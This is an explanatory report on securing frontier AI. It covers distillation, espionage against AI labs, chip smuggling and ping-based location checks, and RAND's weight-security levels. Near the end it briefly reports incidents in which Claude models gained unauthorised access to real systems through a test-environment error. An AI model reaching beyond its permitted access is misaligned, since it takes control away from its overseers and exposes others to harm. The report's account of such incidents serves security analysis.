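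Distillation is harder to call theft, because the developer still has its model and chose to send each answer to a customer. American trade-secret law forbids getting a secret by improper means, including misrepresentation, but allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it. A developer would probably have a stronger case if a distiller used deception to extract reasoning steps that the developer had hidden than if it collected answers that any customer could read. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, allowed for this distinction when he threatened sanctions over distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP [intellectual property] theft".

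Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy. Tom's Hardware mentions the argument that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on pirated books and articles copied from the web. It also cites a *South China Morning Post* report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. That lends some support to the commerce ministry's complaint. But the cases aren't quite equivalent, because Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so nobody needs a false account to use one.

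The strongest objections to the Chinese companies' alleged conduct are therefore the deception and, if the student model can do dangerous things, the loss of safeguards. A researcher who openly trains a small model on a few thousand answers may break the same contract clause, but doesn't deceive anyone or create a dangerous model without safeguards.

### Ideas that fit in a conversation

A rival can use distillation to learn what a model does, but gets only hints of the algorithmic insights its developer used to make it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that such insights yield a roughly threefold gain each year from a given set of chips, so a rival a year behind could in principle close that gap by learning the missing methods, without buying more chips.

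A cap on outgoing data can make stealing a large model take months, but it does almost nothing to protect an idea. A 300-word description of a training method takes up about two kilobytes, which a one-megabit-per-second connection could send in about a sixtieth of a second. Somebody could also say it aloud in two minutes, leaving no record on any computer. The developer can't erase what a person remembers, and usually can't stop its researchers from knowing the methods they use every day.

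Leaks may also be accidental. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors in nine categories, and many of them have little to do with hacking. The experts they consulted thought that human intelligence (gathering information from people) and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures were highly feasible routes for all five classes of attacker. An employee can give away a method by talking too freely at a conference or leaving a screen where a visitor can read it. An amateur who overhears and understands the method may learn as much as a professional spy.

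The study proposes five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each matched to one of those classes. ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as giving people access only to what they need. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information, programmes to detect disloyal or careless staff, networks split into separate parts, and checks on suppliers.

ISL4 and ISL5 could involve isolated buildings, shielded so that stray electronic signals don't escape, and background checks like those governments use. Researchers might face limits on remote work, travel and whom they may talk to. Some of these measures might be impossible without government help.

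From ISL2 upwards, the main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. Someone working on training data, for example, might not know how the final training stage works, so a spy who recruited that person would get only part of the method. But researchers often make progress by comparing notes, and with compartmentalisation, someone who could have solved a problem may never hear about it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because the restrictions have to cover much more of the staff's daily work.

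A company doesn't have to protect its weights and its insights at the same level. If it thinks spies mainly want the weights, it might protect them at level 4, against most state operations, and its insights only at ISL2. But the insight levels build on the weight levels, since stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods. The study leaves each company to decide which insights are worth protecting.

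### Employees, false applicants and foreign services

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom Thiergart mentioned, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage is the more serious offence because it requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

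According to the US Department of Justice, Ding uploaded more than a thousand files to a personal account, starting in May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. At the time, he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. He copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded those. Google discovered the uploads only at the end of 2023.

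Ding had legitimate access to much of what he took, so stronger passwords or locks would not have stopped him. Monitoring might have caught him earlier, and compartmentalisation might have left him with less to take. The conviction doesn't establish how much the two Chinese companies gained from the files.

AI companies now also worry about applicants who already intend to steal. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a *Financial Times* investigation from November 2026 and quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic disclosed that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that foreign governments and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Background checks can catch a false identity but are less useful against threats or bribes made to an honest employee years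 later.

The companies have responded by hiring former spies and investigators and by tightening office security. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its staff. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

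The *Financial Times* relied on one unnamed person for each company's plans, so some details may be wrong. The hires and barriers show that the companies take the danger seriously, but a proven case like Ding's is stronger evidence that the danger is real. Researchers who know that colleagues are watching them may also share less with each other, and that harm is hard to measure.

### When a model's results are worth stealing

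A model's output can also be worth stealing in its own right. On 2 December 2026, the NSA said that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah. In a joint statement, the NSA and other US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. The NSA did not say what the discoveries were, but the report links them to concern about AI models' ability to solve complex mathematical problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies urged people to adopt more advanced encryption immediately.

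Many encryption systems depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If an AI model found a fast enough method for solving one of them, someone who stole a written description of the method could use it to read encrypted messages, including ones intercepted and stored years earlier. The thief wouldn't need the model or the chips to run it. The description might be only a few pages long, so it would be as hard to guard as any other insight. It would be most valuable to a spy in the months before other people changed their encryption.

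## How are AI chips and chipmaking technology kept from barred users?

Stolen weights and methods are of little use without chips to run them on. The US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022, citing possible military uses. A barred user can get round these limits by buying smuggled chips, renting chips that stay in a foreign data centre, or stealing the designs and manufacturing methods needed to make chips at home. Each route needs its own remedy. For instance, tracking a chip's location can expose smuggling but can't identify who is renting it.

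### How smugglers get chips to China

Diversion means moving a lawfully sold chip to a buyer or country barred from having it. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, who gave two reasons why the chip trade makes diversion easy. First, American companies design most of the chips, but factories abroad make them, so American investigators have few chances to stop a shipment. Second, the designers often don't sell directly to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and any of them could divert it.

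A broker in New York pleaded guilty to his part in diverting Nvidia servers in a case worth $2.5 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested another man, whom they accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports. C4ADS (2026), a research group that maps smuggling routes, identified purchases by universities as another way that barred users get chips.

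### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. According to El Español, Reuters reported that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, had helped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reach Chinese companies. No court has ruled on that allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

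The official record contains much less. US authorities opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list. American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

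On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Sending them goods covered by American export controls now requires a licence, which officials will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department cited only a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred. One of the seven belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake and promised to challenge it, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

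The case also shows how slowly the controls can work. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government listed it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents had investigated for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman replied that the department had followed proper procedure. The listing's reach is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told reporters that it lacked the usual footnote covering foreign-made goods, which would matter because factories abroad make most of the chips. The Commerce Department rejects his reading, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

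### How many chips get through?

Nvidia calls diversion insignificant. A spokesperson put the amount found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent" and said it was tiny compared with the computing power China already has. That figure covers only smuggling that led to court cases. Feldgoise thinks anywhere from 50% to 90% of smuggling could be undetected, which would make the true total two to ten times the detected amount.

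Independent estimates are much higher than Nvidia's statement suggests. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, gives an estimate of about 140,000 for 2024 alone, or roughly 10% of China's capacity for training AI models. The upper estimates he cites would raise that share to 40%. Wide ranges are unavoidable because researchers rely largely on indictments and press investigations and have to guess how much smuggling those missed.

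The comparison with China's own chips also gives Nvidia's position little support. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria estimates that China's stock of Chinese-designed chips has the computing power of about a million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. If the 450,000 smuggled chips were on average as powerful as an H100, they would add about 45% to that total. Both numbers are rough, but they would have to be very far off for smuggling to be negligible.

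Physical evidence is harder to get. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, part of its restricted Blackwell generation, through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the internet. The chips' network addresses appeared to be in China. Lava warned that an operator elsewhere could route traffic through China, and that the discovery did not prove a violation.

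### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing data for training an AI model. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a local data centre, and the engineers planned to bring the trained model's weights home. Every chip stayed where its owner had declared it, so a location check would not have detected this.

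Until recently, American export controls generally allowed Chinese users to rent chips in other countries, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimates. Zakaria and a colleague estimate that Chinese users can access computing power equal to almost a million H100s in Thailand, Malaysia and other countries, about as much as all the Chinese-designed chips in China provide. If so, renting is at least as important as smuggling.

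Published model weights give some indirect evidence of the chips that Chinese developers use. Before training, software fills the model with random-looking numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on the type of chip. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that Will Depue, a US researcher, found that traces of this arrangement can survive training. On a B300, he exactly reproduced 445 rows of the starting weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which he could not do on an older H100. He found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. His method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had already disclosed their hardware. But the traces identify only the type of chip, so they can't show whether a company smuggled the chips into China or rented them elsewhere.

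The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. In a December report for Bloomberg, Eastland described it as a first step towards keeping Chinese firms off clusters large enough to train advanced models. Enforcement will depend on whether data-centre operators know who their customers really are. A Chinese developer could rent access through a company registered in another country, much as distillers use resellers to reach American models.

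### Stolen designs and manufacturing secrets

A country that can make its own advanced chips has less need to smuggle or rent them. Linwei Ding was convicted of stealing Google files containing AI chip designs. Manufacturing secrets are also valuable, because a good design is useless to a factory that can't produce it reliably.

South Korean and American courts have dealt with thefts involving memory chips, which AI accelerators need in order to work at full speed. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager, at his first trial, to seven years in prison for passing the company's memory-making methods to CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer. In the United States, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing secrets from the American company Micron and paid a $60 million fine. UMC had been helping Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company, develop memory chips. A federal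 judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024 because prosecutors had not proved their case.

Prosecutors valued Micron's secrets at up to $8.75 billion, but that was their value to Micron, and the thief may have gained far less. Court cases also give no reliable total for the industry. As with model weights, a theft of secrets may go unnoticed or unreported, and unlike a chip theft, it leaves no missing goods to count.

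Companies can also gain access to advanced manufacturing by deception instead of theft. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes Huawei's alleged use of front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips. China also buys much of its chipmaking equipment legally, and stopping theft would not affect those purchases. According to ChinaTalk, China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines, which use ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon, in each of 2024 and 2025. That was nearly two-thirds of the Dutch company ASML's exports of this type. Nick Brown, who studied the trade, thinks China could approach or match American AI chipmaking within a decade if it keeps buying the machines at this rate.

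### How a chip can prove where it is

The most promising way to track chips is to measure how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. Researchers call this ping-based or delay-based location verification. The chip needs a secret key, which the manufacturer builds into the hardware, and the checker needs a "landmark" server at a known location.

The server first sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, which confirms that this particular chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an old reply and play it back. The server also measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be:

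d ≤ vt / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

This gives only a maximum distance, so the chip could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 1,000 km around the server. It is probably well inside that circle, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Several servers in different places can narrow the area to where their circles overlap. The method is good at ruling places out. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that a quick enough reply can "rule out that the chip is further away".

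That is often enough for an export official. Suppose a company has a licence to use its chips in Malaysia, and the landmark server is in Singapore. The southern tip of China's Hainan island is just under 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out all of mainland China. The check is harder near the Chinese border, where the server must be close by and the time limit much shorter.

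A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply may have moved to China, or it may be in Malaysia on a congested network. The checker can repeat the test and use the fastest result, which is the one least delayed by congestion. If the replies are still slow, officials have a reason to investigate but no proof of smuggling.

### Relays, stolen keys and silent chips

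A smuggler couldn't beat the check by leaving an ordinary computer in Malaysia to pass the challenge on to the chip in China, because only the chip can sign the reply, and the signal would still have to travel to China and back. A smuggler could gain some time by sending the signal through the air by radio or laser, at nearly 300,000 km per second. A cautious checker should therefore assume that a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away, instead of 1,000 km. That limit would still rule out Hainan in the Singapore example.

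Key theft is a more serious threat. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in a computer in Malaysia, which would answer location checks promptly while the real chip was being used in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying a chip by physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Manufacturers can also make keys harder to extract, and the same hardware security supports features that protect model weights on the chip. CSIS complained that a draft of the Chip Security Act, a proposed American tracking law, did not specify what would happen if someone broke into the protected part of the chip or faked its signals.

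A smuggler could also keep the chip off the internet so that it never answers a challenge. The checker therefore has to treat a missing reply as a warning. But an honest owner may have switched the chip off, stored it or thrown it away after a fault. For the system to work, owners would have to account for chips that stop replying, and officials would need enough staff to check some of their explanations.

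A useful benchmark for location verification would therefore need to specify several things:

- **Error radius:** how far a chip could be from its approved site and still pass. A radius of 1,000 km may be enough in Malaysia but would be useless in Taiwan, which is less than 200 km from mainland China.
- **Frequency:** how often each chip must reply, and how many missed checks trigger an investigation. Monthly checks would eventually expose a chip that had moved for good, but a smuggler could have several weeks' start.
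- **Resistance to tampering:** how much time, money and expertise an attacker needs to steal a key or fake a reply. Independent experts with physical access to the chips should try this before anyone relies on the system.

### Inspections, declarations and the CSET study

Officials can check a chip's location without relying on signals from it. A September 2026 CSET study assessed five kinds of location check by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Feldgoise, only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria.

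| Method | How it works | CSET's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the data centre and checks the chips | Meets all four criteria |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips away for someone to examine | Not secure enough |
| Video inspection | The owner shows an inspector the chips on camera | Not secure enough |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a record of the owner's chips | Not secure enough |
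| Geolocation | The chip's location comes from satellites (GPS), the networks it connects to, or the delay of a signal | Only the delay-based (ping) method meets all four criteria |

Feldgoise and his colleagues also compared the costs of the two methods that qualified by simulating more than ten million scenarios. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This is strong evidence that pings are cheaper under the assumptions the team considered, but a simulation can't establish how hard real smugglers would work to defeat them. Feldgoise thinks pings have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

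The two methods work better together. Pings can cover many chips cheaply and pick out suspicious sites for an inspector to visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also recommends saving on-site inspections for high-risk exports because they take so much labour. It warns that owners could stage a video tour or use AI to fake one.

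An owner's signed declaration, or attestation, is the cheapest option but also the weakest, because it gives officials no independent evidence and smugglers already falsify paperwork. It can still be useful in court, since a prosecutor may find it easier to prove that an owner lied than to trace every chip.

### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, the US Congress was considering three bills that together covered smuggling, remote access and chipmaking equipment.

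| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require a way to track or take stock of advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that it can detect diversion |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern, and limit Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, first through talks with allies and then by applying American rules to foreign companies |

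Negotiators were trying to attach all three to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved another. Support for the chip measures grew in November.

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the three bills needed to be included in the final package, Eastland reported, citing unnamed people close to the negotiations. At the time of her report, the final text was not yet public and Congress had not yet passed it.

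It was also unclear how long the AI Overwatch Act's sales ban would last. Eastland described it as lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues had described an updated version as permanent. The MATCH Act had become slightly milder. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the newer one would require them to get American permission.

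The Chip Security Act leaves much of its detail to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the department up to a year to introduce the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including pings and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. The choice of method could matter more than whether the bill passes, because a requirement that companies could meet with a declaration would do far less than one that demanded tested, frequent pings.

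### Does the tracking work?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not answer requests to confirm his account.

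Nvidia's actions since then support Foster's view that tracking is possible. On 30 November it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can help them prove to American auditors where their chips are. The software collects measurements such as power use, temperature and network delay, and the chip signs them with a certificate that Nvidia installs during manufacturing, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). Nvidia told Hardwareluxx that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips (*KI-Chip-Exporte*).

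The association's word "untested" is harder to dismiss, because running software on cooperative customers' machines doesn't show that it can withstand a smuggler with physical access to the chip. The new requirement also covers only one group of buyers. The bill would help officials find diverted chips, but it contains no way to disable them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect.

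### The case against chip controls

Chip controls cost American and allied companies sales. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Jensen Huang has long argued that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market. If they can't, Chinese customers will buy domestic chips instead, which helps firms such as Huawei fund better ones.

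However, American companies might not recover all their lost sales even if the US lifted every restriction, because Beijing has also limited imports. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese permission to enter the mainland.

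Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint, and that people will find a way round any single control. That is a good reason not to depend on chip controls alone, but a control that some people evade can still slow a rival down. Zakaria estimates that the US has computing power equal to more than 30 million H100s, at least ten times what China can use even with rented chips. Export controls are only one cause of that gap, since American companies have also spent far more on data centres.

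Tracking could also make buyers distrust the chips. In 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and a remote shutdown function (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies building in any such backdoor. Buyers in friendly countries may have similar worries, and Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicts that Chinese manufacturers would advertise their chips as "tracking-free".

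Supporters reply that the bill doesn't require anything that could shut a chip down. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause ruling out any requirement for a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip working outside an approved area). The clause answers the fear of deliberate sabotage, but any extra software could still have flaws that an attacker might exploit.

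The privacy risk depends largely on how much data the system collects. A ping needs only the chip's identity and its reply time, which reveal nothing about what the chip is computing. Fleet Intelligence also gathers power use and temperature, which could reveal how heavily a customer is using its machines. Dataquest notes that the bill also raises the possibility of checking what tasks chips are running. A foreign bank or government might accept a ping but reasonably refuse to let an American company monitor its work.

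## What is a security benchmark, and how do AI companies measure up?

A security benchmark is a stated set of measures or test results that shows whether a system has reached a given level of protection. A benchmark for checking the location of chips might specify an error radius and how often each chip must reply. The best-known benchmarks for model weights are the five RAND published in 2024, one for each of its security levels. Security benchmarks are unrelated to the benchmarks that compare what AI models can do.

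### Goals, controls and test results

People use "security benchmark" to mean a goal, a list of controls or a test result. A goal specifies the attackers a system should stop. A list of controls sets out what a company should do to stop them, such as encrypting files or guarding a building. A test result records what happened when somebody tried to break in.

Suppose a developer's goal is to stop a dishonest employee from stealing its weights. As a control, it changes its software so that no employee can open the weights file directly. To test its security, it hires outside experts and gives them an ordinary employee's login and three months to copy the weights. The company could install the control correctly and still fail the test if someone had left a spare copy on an old server. It could also pass the test and later lose the weights to a thief more skilled than the experts. The public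 cares about the goal, but nobody can directly observe whether a company has met it, so controls and tests have to serve as evidence.

RAND defines each level by a goal and calls the accompanying list of controls a "benchmark". Some of these require the company to run tests. The goals are worded cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its class of attacker, or most of that class's operations, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this.

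RAND first assigned controls to levels using its experts' feasibility scores for 38 attack methods. It put a control against a particular method in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 out of 5 for that method. It then revised the lists with the experts over several rounds, partly to add backup defences in case others failed.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the controls on RAND's list |
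|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | A log of who opens the weights; a second proof of identity at login; software updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a break-in test by an outside firm; staff on call day and night to deal with breaches |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff; elite outside testers who start with an employee's login; two independent layers of security |
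| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | Hardware limits on all data leaving the weights' environment; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network or inside special tamper-proof devices; no one ever alone with the system; eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and proves which code is running before releasing the keys. An independent layer is a defence that should hold even if every other layer fails.

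The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed mainly over details at SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company that completes the SL2 list can therefore be fairly confident of meeting the SL2 goal, but completing the SL4 list is weaker evidence of meeting the SL4 goal. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, partly because some of the necessary hardware didn't exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a standard for it.

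### Who can read the weights?

At SL1, the first of the five levels, the developer gives relevant groups of staff access to the weights and records which account opened them and when. It trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company machines.

At SL2, the whole development team may still have access to the weights, but only through the company's internal network. Each person must confirm their identity with a physical security key and repeat this after a short period, such as a minute. The company also blocks stray copies of the weights or searches its network for them.

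The largest change comes at SL3, where even authorised staff can no longer open the file and read it. RAND suggests three ways for them to work instead:

- They can use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer.
- They can run any code they like on a machine that strictly limits how much data comes out.
- They can work freely in a sealed room whose computers have no outside connections.

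RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the output-limited machines and 50 to use the isolated network. Only 20 could make full copies of the weights, and each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Much popular software for debugging models or studying their inner workings reads the weights directly, so researchers would have to change how they work.

SL4 moves these restrictions from software into hardware. Every connection to the weights passes through simple, specialised chips that can't run arbitrary programs. No outside company may have access, and even two employees acting together can't reach the machines without someone else's approval. At SL5, RAND expects the weights of a model in service to sit inside devices that can answer requests but physically can't output the weights. There is no system for recovering lost keys, because it would give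 thieves another way in, so a company that loses its keys also loses the data.

The number of people who can read the weights thus falls from a whole department to almost nobody. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer must cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces could ease the dispute, since a researcher who can run experiments without reading the weights has less need to access them.

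RAND's numbers for SL3 also show how precise a benchmark has to be. RAND gives 1% of the weights' size per year as an example of a limit on total output, but it also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 approved researchers. For a one-terabyte model, a single account could take out 1.2% in a year, and all 50 could take out 60%. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will store each weight in only four bits. If the original used 16 bits per weight, a thief using all 50 accounts could take a complete compressed copy in five months. These figures are only examples, but an auditor would need to know which limit to enforce.

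The SL4 limit is tighter because it covers every connection. At 5% of the weights' size per year, a full copy would take 20 years to leak. With the 14-fold compression that researchers have achieved on one small model, it would take about 17 months.

### The case for benchmarks

The argument that AI companies need security benchmarks has four premises:

1. Spending on security does not show how strong the security is.
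2. Builders cannot design to a target that nobody has stated.
3. Buyers and regulators need a pass mark.
4. A company that accepts slower work while its rivals do not will lose ground.

Heavy spending doesn't guarantee security. Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies had all invested heavily in security before they suffered breaches or leaks. But low spending can still show that a developer falls short of a given level. RAND calls for a security team of at least two dozen people at SL3, or 5% of the company's staff if that is more, and about 100 people at SL4. A developer with five security staff is therefore almost certainly not at SL4, while one with 200 may or may not be.

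Builders also need a target. An engineer installing network cables has to know how much data may leave the site, and one ordering chips has to know whether they must support confidential computing. This need alone does not justify a shared benchmark, because a company could set these targets privately, and its own security team understands its systems better than outsiders do. RAND wants a shared benchmark because a single security team with unusual views could expose many people outside the company to harm.

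Regulators need a pass mark because leading developers have promised stronger security for more dangerous models, and outsiders can't hold them to that promise without knowing what "stronger" means. The case is weaker for ordinary customers, because a business that sends requests to a model mainly wants its own data kept safe and may lose nothing if somebody copies the weights. A pass mark is more useful to a developer choosing a data-centre operator or deciding whether a customer may run the model on its own premises. RAND acknowledges that a benchmark can also do harm if a company concentrates on the benchmark's list and neglects a danger that isn't on it.

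The claim about competition is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect well. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the security of AI companies, thinks stronger protection would slow down work on models and have a real economic cost, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates of how much the strictest controls would reduce productivity. A company would also lose ground if a rival got its weights, which gives it some selfish reason to protect them. But it wouldn't bear all the harm if a thief used the model for cyberattacks, so it will probably spend less on protection than the public would want.

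A benchmark alone doesn't remove this pressure, because a company can ignore it and work faster than a competitor that complies. Removing it would take a requirement on all the competitors, and a national law might not reach foreign ones. The fourth premise is therefore an argument for a common rule, though legislators would still need a benchmark to put in it.

### Can any benchmark deal with a determined state?

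Some security experts doubt that anything can keep out a state determined to break in. RAND partly agrees. In 2024 it thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from such a state.

But protection can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. Suppose an operation has a 20% chance of success against a poorly protected developer and a 2% chance against a well-protected one. After ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 89% against the first and 18% against the second. Good protection may also force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations on a theft that would otherwise have needed only a routine one. The objection does apply to claims that SL5 guarantees security, particularly because the owner can't get stolen weights back.

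A different worry is that the levels measure obedience to policy instead of security, and some of RAND's controls do invite this criticism. One SL2 control is for managers to publicly support a "security mindset", which they could do in one email. Even a sensible policy fails if people forget it or make mistakes. RAND mentions that people have sent millions of emails meant for the American military to Mali by typing .ml instead of .mil. From SL3 upwards, RAND therefore wants companies to enforce their rules through software wherever they can.

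RAND also asks for tests that a company can't pass with paperwork alone. At SL3, outside testers see the system's design and code, and attack each layer of security separately. If one layer fails, the whole system fails the test. At SL4, a program inside the weights' environment keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet. If a message gets out, the environment isn't isolated, even if company policy requires it to be.

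A recent mistake shows why such tests matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models reached the internet because of a configuration error in an outside company's test environment. The environment was for evaluating models rather than guarding weights, but a program that continually tried to contact the internet might have revealed the error earlier.

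The objection is strongest when a company assesses its own security. At SL4, RAND asks for the controls in FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general standard for cloud services, but doesn't require certification. It also leaves out the formal assessment that goes with one of its SL3 requirements.

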